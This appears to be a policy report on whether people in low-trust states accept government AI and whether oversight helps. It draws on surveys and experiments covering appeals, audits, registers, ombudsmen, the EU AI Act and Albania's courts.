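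### Why Brazilians leaned towards firms

Brazilians chose a proposal from technology firms over one from government about 52% of the time. South Africans favoured firms by slightly more, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from an even split. This is partly because the South African sample included very few people with little education, so the researchers gave some of their answers up to 16 times the normal weight.

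Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people favour non-state bodies where the state is less well equipped to govern complex technologies. They cite a 2016 study by Milner, Nielson and Findley, which compared Ugandans' preferences for foreign aid and for government programmes. The comparison is distant, because a foreign donor who pays for a clinic in Uganda has little to gain from cheating its patients, whereas a technology firm that writes its own rules has an obvious interest in making them weak.

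The explanation also fits poorly with the details of the experiment. Brazilians and South Africans leaned towards firms only on AI in the workplace, not on policing or warfare. If they doubted the state's ability in general, the same doubt should have appeared in policing, where many people have direct experience of how well the state performs. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest a simpler reason in their supplement, which is that people may see the workplace as a matter for the private sector.

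Pew's figures fit the weak-state explanation in Brazil, where only 36% trusted their country to regulate AI, but not in South Africa or India. In South Africa 64% did and in India 89%, yet Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents there did not clearly prefer government to firms. The samples differ, since Pew interviewed people face to face in all three countries and Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people online. Still, it is hard to argue that Indians were indifferent between government and firms because they thought the state could not do the job.

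People may instead be comparing how much they trust the government with how much they trust technology companies. Respondents in most of the seven countries trusted technology companies more than their government, and the difference was especially large in India and South Africa. Someone who trusts the government moderately but technology companies more has a reason to choose the companies. Lundgren and Tallberg asked every respondent about both, so they could test whether the difference in trust predicts the choice better than trust in government alone.

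This result is too close to even for a Brazilian regulator to draw strong conclusions from it. Brazilians' preference for safety over innovation was more than three times as large, and their preference for international over national rules nearly twice as large.

### Whether people expect regulation to work

Between January and April 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries, mostly by telephone or face to face, and 3,605 in the United States. It asked how much they trusted China, the United States, the European Union (EU) and their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% had a lot of or some trust in their own country, and 32% had not too much or none. The share with at least some trust in their own country was lowest in Greece (22%), followed by Argentina (33%), Brazil (36%) and Italy (37%).

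Trust was highest in India, at 89%, and 71% of Indians had "a lot" of trust. But 35% of Indian adults had heard nothing about AI, and another 19% did not answer when Pew asked whether they had. At least some of the people who expressed trust must therefore have been judging India rather than anything they knew about AI regulation, which is another example of measurement overlap.

Pew asked about trust in the country rather than its government, which may have raised the results for some states with low trust in government. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 22% of French people trusted their national government, but 47% in Pew's survey trusted France to regulate AI. In the United Kingdom the figures were 33% and 57%. Part of the difference comes from the scales, because the OECD treats a middling answer as neutral while Pew counts "some trust" as trust. But "France" also includes courts, civil servants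 and independent agencies, so a regulator in a low-trust state may have a better reputation than the cabinet.

Other polls agree with Pew on the average but not on individual countries. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute, found the most trust in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in Europe and North America. It ranked the United States last, at 31%, and put Singapore at 81%, but five countries ranked below the United States in Pew's survey. The surveys cover different sets of countries and ask about different things (a government could regulate responsibly without being effective), so a country's exact rank means little.

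### The party in power and feelings about AI

In most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats (both groups include independents who lean towards the party).

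Two later figures show how much such opinions can shift when the government changes. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026. The table shows the share of people with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
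|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Distrust of the government as a regulator of AI rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. Because these shifts partly offset each other, distrust among all adults rose by only 5 points, from 62% to 67%. This pattern looks more like what König calls specific support, which depends on who is in office, than a settled view of American institutions.

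The Next Web (2026) links the low confidence to the federal government's failure to produce a coherent framework for regulating AI. That might explain why Democrats lost confidence, but not why Republicans gained it. Party may not fully explain the changes either, because AI policy also changed with the president. Views of companies moved in the same direction as views of the government, and for Republicans by almost the same amount, so Republicans may have become more relaxed about AI in general, or about the country's direction under their own president.

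In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited group had this trust, compared with 16% of the concerned group. However, only one Greek in ten was mainly excited. Confidence in regulation may make people less worried about AI, and the OECD found that such confidence goes with optimism about the government's own use of AI. People who see little danger in AI may also assume that it will be easy to regulate. Age probably adds to the Greek gap, since 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35.

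Together, the two surveys suggest that regulators' strongest potential supporters may be the people with the least confidence in them. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a risk were the most supportive of regulation, while Pew found that people who were mainly concerned about AI were the least likely to think their country could regulate it effectively.

### The EU, the United States and China

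People who do not trust their own government to regulate AI might prefer a foreign or international body. In the median country, 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, almost as many as trusted their own country. Only 37% trusted the United States, and 27% trusted China.

These answers depend heavily on people's general opinion of each power. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the figures for the EU were 61% and 17%.

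The EU is the most important case, because its AI Act binds member states. Pew's survey included nine of them.

| EU member | Trust own country | Trust the EU | EU's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 16 |
| Italy | 37% | 42% | 5 |
| France | 47% | 47% | 0 |
| Poland | 53% | 44% | −9 |
| Spain | 55% | 61% | 6 |
| Sweden | 55% | 54% | −1 |
| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 0 |
| Netherlands | 68% | 68% | 0 |
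| Germany | 70% | 71% | 1 |

Greeks clearly trusted the EU more than their own country to regulate AI. At least 16% of them must have trusted the EU but not Greece, and EU rules could reassure that group. But Greeks trusted the EU less than people in any of the other eight countries did, and 58% distrusted it. In France, another low-trust state, people trusted the EU no more than their own country. Pew did not survey Bulgaria, Latvia or Slovakia, so Greece and France are limited evidence about low-trust members in general.

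Across the nine countries, trust in the national regulator and trust in the EU correlate at about 0.9. Where people have little trust in their national regulator, they usually have little trust in the EU as well. Some may have lost trust in all public institutions, and others may realise that national officials will carry out much of what the EU decides.

Supporters of different parties can also disagree when national totals are equal. In Hungary, 45% of people who liked Fidesz, the governing party at the time, trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 65% of people who disliked it. If Fidesz supporters also had more trust in Hungary's own regulation, as supporters of governing parties did in most countries, moving a decision from Hungary to the EU would please the party's opponents and annoy its supporters. The gap was wider in Germany, where 43% of people who liked the right-wing populist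 party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those who didn't.

Outside Europe, Nigeria is the clearest case of people trusting foreign powers more than their own country. Only 46% of Nigerians trusted Nigeria to regulate AI, while 79% trusted the United States, 79% China and 72% the EU. About a third of Nigerians had heard nothing about AI. Nigerians may admire how these foreign powers govern, or assume that whoever builds the technology knows how to control it.

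Latin Americans did not share this view. In Brazil, 36% trusted their own country to regulate AI, 35% trusted the United States, 32% China and 26% the EU. Yet Brazilians in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred international rules to national ones. The experiment described international rules as ones that many countries agree on, presumably including Brazil. People may support such rules without wanting the United States, China or the EU to write them on their behalf.

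## Whether oversight can make up for low trust

A regulator can do little about how much people trust the government, but it can change how closely the government's AI is checked. Oversight (laws, regulators, audits, courts and appeal routes) might lead people to accept a system even if they distrust the agency that runs it. It might also make no difference, because the state usually appoints the people who do the checking.

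### What oversight could achieve

People may see a decision as legitimate, meaning that the authority had a right to make it, because they had a voice in it, because the process was fair or because the results are good. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes three studies in which British respondents thought AI contributed less to legitimacy than politicians, citizens and human experts did. They thought it contributed more through good results than through voice or fair process.

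A faster benefits system may improve results while giving claimants no more say and making decisions harder to question. Oversight has to give them that say and a fair process. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a practical test of fair process: someone affected by a decision should be able to see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy.

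Oversight can succeed in three ways that don't always occur together. Agencies and firms can comply with the rules, citizens can use complaint and appeal routes, and the public can accept the systems. If a regulator quietly makes a police force drop a biased model, compliance improves but few people hear about it. More people may complain when an appeals office works well, and a minister could mistake the complaints for a sign of falling acceptance.

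Trust could affect complaints in either direction. Distrustful people have more reason to suspect a mistake but less reason to expect a fair hearing.

### Organised distrust and inherited distrust

One argument is that oversight works because it is designed around distrust of people in power. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, takes this idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who called it the paradox of democracy. Elections, independent courts and limited terms of office are all based on distrust, and they make it reasonable for citizens to trust the system as a whole. Citizens can trust it even if they doubt that officials are honest, as long as they believe that someone would catch the dishonest ones.

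Laux applies this to the people who oversee AI, since they may also be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes six principles:

- Justification: an agency shows evidence that its human overseers can do the job.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't become too close to the firms they audit.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, in case one is corrupt or mistaken.
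- Limited competence: overseers check each other, and none can take over the others' powers.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can appeal and go to court.
- Transparency: the public can see how the oversight works and how well it performs.

The principles sometimes conflict. For example, an auditor who rotates often has less time to learn how a system works. Laux's argument is also theoretical, and he offers no evidence from low-trust states. But if he is right, these states need oversight most, because officials there probably do more that oversight should catch. They could also benefit most, because more of their people need reassurance.

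The opposing argument is that people who distrust the state will also distrust a regulator it appoints. Someone who thinks ministers give jobs to their friends will probably think the head of the AI regulator was chosen that way too. The regulator's assurances would then convince only people who already trusted the state.

These arguments lead to different predictions about the gap in acceptance between trusting and distrusting people. In the invented example below, half the population trusts the government, and a new safeguard raises overall acceptance of an AI system by 7 points.

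| Share who accept the system | People who trust the government | People who don't | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| With it, if oversight works as organised distrust | 52% | 42% | 47% |
| With it, if the regulator inherits distrust | 62% | 32% | 47% |

An experiment that reported only the overall rise could not tell the two apart.

### When the government describes its own safeguards

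The Belgian experiment on ethical AI that the Manchester review describes was one of a series. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest report on two of them in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*. Respondents read that the federal government was using AI to spot potholes, pick out tax returns likely to be fraudulent and follow crowds at events through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security.

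Some respondents then read about one or more safeguards. In the first experiment, these included independent data lawyers hired by the government to supervise the projects, and a rule that AI decisions must always be explainable. In the second, they included officials who would evaluate the AI's output before any final decision, extra checks where the risk of discrimination was high, and a tamper-proof record of every attempt to access data.

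*DIGI4FED*, the final report of a project for Belgium's science policy office (BELSPO), found that none of these safeguards, alone or combined, reliably raised trust in government or support for the policy. Existing attitudes predicted people's answers far better. People who worried about privacy or had experienced discrimination were less trusting and less supportive, and people who trusted the government were more willing to give it data.

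The experiments could have missed small effects. The second split 756 respondents into eight groups, probably one for each combination of its three messages, so about half would have seen each message. A comparison between two groups of 378 would usually detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but would miss one of 0.1 about seven times in ten.

BELSPO concludes that people interpret new information in line with what they already think. That would fit inherited distrust, as would one respondent's description of privacy as "the magic word government uses when it suits them". But the report gives only average effects, and an average near zero could mean either that the messages affected nobody or that they reassured trusting people and irritated distrustful ones.

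All the safeguards were also the government's own. Even the independent lawyers worked for it, and no message mentioned a court, an outside regulator or a right of appeal. The results are therefore good evidence that a government gains little by vouching for itself, but much weaker evidence against organised distrust, which depends on checks by someone outside the government.

Giving people some control had more effect than describing safeguards. In a third experiment, 402 people read about a platform through which government bodies would exchange data. Trust fell among those who also saw a list of the types of data involved, but neither fell nor rose among those who saw the list and could choose which types to share. A tax office could hardly offer the same choice, because tax evaders would withhold the data that would expose them.

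Oversight can lower acceptance even when it works. In a separate sample of 266 people, the Belgian researchers told some participants about SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system that a court had stopped. These participants trusted and supported a Belgian data project less than those who read only about the project. Although the court had protected the public, people who read about its ruling also learned that governments build unlawful systems. In a follow-up with 402 people, strongly negative news articles had no more effect than mild ones. The researchers suspect this was because the mild articles also mentioned problems.

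### Appeals, explanations and human review

British studies seem to disagree about whether a right of appeal makes people more accepting of AI. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) ran a conjoint experiment on AI that processes visa and parking permit applications. An appeals system made people more accepting of the AI, as did greater transparency and accuracy. But in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, a British study of welfare benefits, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) found that a right of appeal made no significant difference. The Max Planck Society says that the appeal slightly increased trust, but the estimated effect on people's preferences was small enough to be due to chance.

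Horvath and colleagues varied the features of AI systems, while Dong and colleagues made people choose between AI and a public servant. A right of appeal may make one AI system more acceptable than another without making people prefer it to a human. Dong and colleagues also told participants only that an appeal procedure existed, not that it would provide the prompt and impartial second look that *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for.

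Horvath and colleagues found little evidence that people's individual characteristics changed the results. If that includes trust in government, safeguards raise acceptance about equally among trusting and distrusting people, which neither argument predicts. The finding is still encouraging for regulators in low-trust states, because the United Kingdom is one. But British courts and tribunals mostly work, so respondents had reason to think an appeal would get a real hearing.

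Explanations have had mixed results too. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) found in two experiments that people trusted police algorithms more when they received an explanation, and that the kind of explanation may not matter. If so, people may be responding to the effort of explaining rather than the content, and a police force could reassure them with an explanation that reveals nothing. *When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025) found that explainability was unrelated to whether people in Estonia intended to use government chatbots. The results may differ because people care more about why the police have picked them out than about how a chatbot works.

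Human review reassures people, but it often fails to catch errors. Laux cites evidence that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. He also cites a survey of oversight policies, which concluded that most people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to make overseers aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement is hard to enforce and that the focus on suppliers neglects other causes, such as the setting in which people use the system. For example, a reviewer with two minutes for each case will probably approve the system's output even if they know about automation bias.

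Experimenters have studied independent audits less, although audits are the safeguard closest to organised distrust. Laux points out that developers who need an outside assessment under the AI Act can choose their own auditor, who may be lenient to get more work. Such an audit is unlikely to reassure people who already distrust the authorities.

Removing safeguards seems to matter more than adding them. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, trust fell by about a point when people read that they had little practical chance to challenge the AI, whereas the Belgian messages about safeguards changed almost nothing. People may already assume that ordinary safeguards exist, and so react more strongly to hearing that one is missing than to hearing that one is in place. If so, a regulator would do more for acceptance by preventing failures than by advertising its work.

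None of these studies establishes whether safeguards raise acceptance more or less among distrustful people than among others. The closest evidence is from Lundgren and Tallberg, whose more trusting respondents had a stronger preference for rules written by government, as we would expect if distrust of government extends to the rules it writes. A direct test would measure people's trust first, then vary whether the agency itself, a ministry or a court checks the AI.

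### Courts, prosecutors and ombudsmen

People may trust a particular institution even when they have little trust in the state. In Albania, only 11.6% of people trusted public institutions in 2024. But according to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report*, 50% of the public and 69% of companies rated the independence of the country's courts and judges as fairly or very good. The questions differ, and people can think a court is independent but expect it to take years. Still, the gap suggests that people who distrust the state don't always distrust its courts to the same degree.

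These courts have been through an unusually severe review. Over nine years, ending in March 2026, special bodies re-examined every serving judge and prosecutor, and 456 of the 804 cases (57%) ended in dismissal or termination. Before this, inherited distrust of the courts would have been reasonable, because someone who appealed against a government decision could easily have come before a judge who later lost the job.

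It is unclear whether the reform improved the courts' reputation. The share of the public with a good opinion of the courts' independence rose only from 47% to 50% between 2025 and 2026. Among companies, it rose from 40% to 69%, a suspiciously large change for one year.

Albania also has a special anti-corruption prosecutor, SPAK, which investigated the heads of AKSHI, the agency behind the AI minister Diella. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *2025 Rule of Law brief*, reports that public trust in SPAK is rising. So a new body can earn trust even in a state that most people distrust. SPAK probably earned it by prosecuting powerful people, but an AI regulator rarely gets to do anything so visible. Most harmful algorithms also involve no crime, so a prosecutor cannot replace a regulator.

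An effective overseer can come under political pressure. The European Commission reports that members of Albania's government and parliament publicly attacked SPAK, the country's special anti-corruption prosecution body, after its work led to the suspension of a senior official. In February 2026 there was a proposal to stop courts from suspending ministers under criminal investigation. Eight Albanian judges and prosecutors have police protection. An AI regulator that depends on ministers for its budget and appointments would find such pressure hard to resist.

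A right to go to court is also of little use to people who can't afford a lawyer. In 2025, Albania recorded only 924 cases of secondary legal aid, which covers representation in court. If the state scored benefit claims automatically, one faulty model could lead to more disputes than that in a week.

An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies for free, avoids this problem. Smith and colleagues describe an example in their study of Revenue NSW. After the agency automated the seizure of unpaid debts, complaints surged and the state ombudsman opened an inquiry. The inquiry found that the agency could legally seize the money, but that full automation was unlawful because the law required a person to use judgement in each case. The agency introduced human oversight of the seizures in 2019.

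An Australian government AI model for identifying vulnerable debtors became widely accepted when only about a quarter of Australians thought people in government could be trusted. This is a promising result for oversight where trust is low. However, the evidence of acceptance comes from documents and from interviews with people who built, ran or regulated the system or represented citizens' interests, not from a survey of debtors. The model also spares people from having money seized. A model that chose whom to pursue might have met much more resistance, regardless of what the ombudsman did.

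### The EU as an outside anchor

A country can also tie its oversight to rules that its own government cannot easily change. For EU members, the main example is the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits and several kinds of policing. The second applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

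The Act may do less to raise trust in low-trust states than its European origin suggests. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and people who distrust the state may distrust them too. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the Act also relies heavily on private bodies to set technical standards and check whether systems meet them, which could weaken democratic oversight. As Pew's survey showed, in countries where people distrust their own country's regulation of AI, they usually have little trust in the EU's.

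The EU AI Act's definition of AI could leave out some harmful systems. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) notes that the European Commission's guidelines exclude some simple statistical methods, and that automated systems that only follow fixed rules may also fall outside the definition. Robodebt, which averaged people's incomes, might not have counted as AI. A national law could cover every automated decision about a person, whatever the technology.

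Countries that want to join the EU have a further incentive, because they must first meet its conditions on courts and corruption. Albania opened accession talks in 2022 and had begun negotiations on every group of topics by November 2025. The Commission and groups such as Transparency International now publish regular assessments of its judges and prosecutors, which makes it harder for a government to weaken them unnoticed. This pressure has limits, since the political attacks on SPAK continued during the talks.

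### Public registers

A public register lists the algorithms that government bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first registers in September 2020, and a later survey counted 34 in the EU. Registers are cheap and don't require anyone to trust an official's judgement, so they might suit a low-trust state.

In practice, agencies decide much of what goes into AI registers. Peljto and colleagues cite research finding that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers mostly covered uncontroversial tasks and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The EU's database of high-risk systems will have a similar gap, because the public cannot see the section for law enforcement, migration and border control, which are some of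 the uses that people have most reason to worry about.

Registers seem to improve compliance. Having to fill in an entry made Dutch civil servants think about whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks. The researcher who studied them called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". But Dutch watchdogs and oversight authorities found the published information of limited use.

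*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal register, argues that a register can keep trust stable on the surface but may erode it over time if it becomes the end of scrutiny rather than the start. Someone has to read the entries, ask questions and publish the answers, which is harder where journalists work under threat. According to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, recorded attacks on journalists in Albania rose from 24 in 2024 to 45 in 2025. A register there would probably need an ombudsman or auditor required to inspect the listed systems. Otherwise, each agency would be describing its own work, as the Belgian government did in the experiments.

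### Starting with simple tasks

Governments can also start with tasks that leave little room for judgement. People in the British permit experiment generally wanted more human involvement, but for parking permits they preferred officials to have limited discretion. Kleizen and colleagues suggest that governments may avoid damaging trust by concentrating on less sensitive uses, such as chatbots, rather than risk profiling.

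In Estonia, Alishani and Homburg found no relation between people's trust in government and whether they intended to use government chatbots. Usefulness and trust in the technology mattered more. If this holds elsewhere, low trust is less of an obstacle for simple, voluntary services, and a government can win users by making those services work well. But the study measured intentions, and Estonians have more experience than most people with digital services that work.

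Success with a chatbot will not necessarily make people accept a fraud model. It may even worry them if they think the government is using harmless services to prepare the way for intrusive ones. BELSPO reports that Belgian civil society groups feared this, and that public bodies could overlook the fear because they focused on making each project safe. Albania's Diella went from helping with forms to serving as a minister in about eight months. A government could address the concern by committing in law to an independent review before it extends a system to decisions that can harm people.

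Starting small also limits the damage if something fails. Dong and colleagues cite research in which people who lost trust in one agency's AI also lost trust in other agencies' AI. A careless welfare office can therefore reduce trust in a careful tax office's AI, so every agency has an interest in common standards.

### When distrust is justified

The experiments measure success by higher acceptance, but people are right to reject a bad system. Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a program that scored welfare applications for possible fraud. According to the Max Planck Society, it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. A campaign to make residents more comfortable with the program would have harmed them. The city abandoned it after criticism from advocacy groups and researchers, and an evaluation found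 significant shortcomings.

This is a practical problem for regulators, because many have a mandate to promote AI as well as control it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that one purpose of the AI Act is to encourage people and organisations to adopt AI. The OECD describes public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of the government uses of AI it reviewed. But resistance is sometimes the first sign that a system is faulty, as it was with the complaints about Revenue NSW.

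Laux proposes aiming for well-placed trust, meaning trust in systems that deserve it. When Belgians saw which data the government planned to exchange, their trust fell. A regulator would stop publishing this information if it wanted only acceptance, but to achieve well-placed trust it would keep publishing and find out whether the exchange was really necessary.

People seem to respond to an AI system's quality when they know about it. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the loss of trust in government that British participants expected correlated more strongly with the increase in claims an AI program wrongly rejected (about 0.4) than with the time it saved (0.21 to 0.25). Real claimants rarely know a system's error rate, so a regulator could help them by publishing it.

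Claimants should also have a say in what counts as a good system. In another American experiment, Dong and colleagues had 800 people, half of them claimants, compare pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as other people did, but gave wrongful rejections nearly the same weight. An overseer who relied on general public opinion would be too willing to approve a fast system that made more mistakes.

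Acceptance still matters despite this objection, because distrust can be misplaced too. Dong and colleagues warn that people who fear a false accusation of fraud may not apply for benefits they need. If the system is accurate and its errors are easy to correct, those people would be better off trusting it.

A regulator could therefore publish the results of independent audits of two systems, one that passed and one that failed, and then ask the public how acceptable each system is. If distrustful people accept the first more than the second, the audit is helping them tell good systems from bad ones, even if their overall acceptance stays low. If they rate both the same, they probably don't believe the auditor or haven't heard about the audits, and the regulator needs to find out which.
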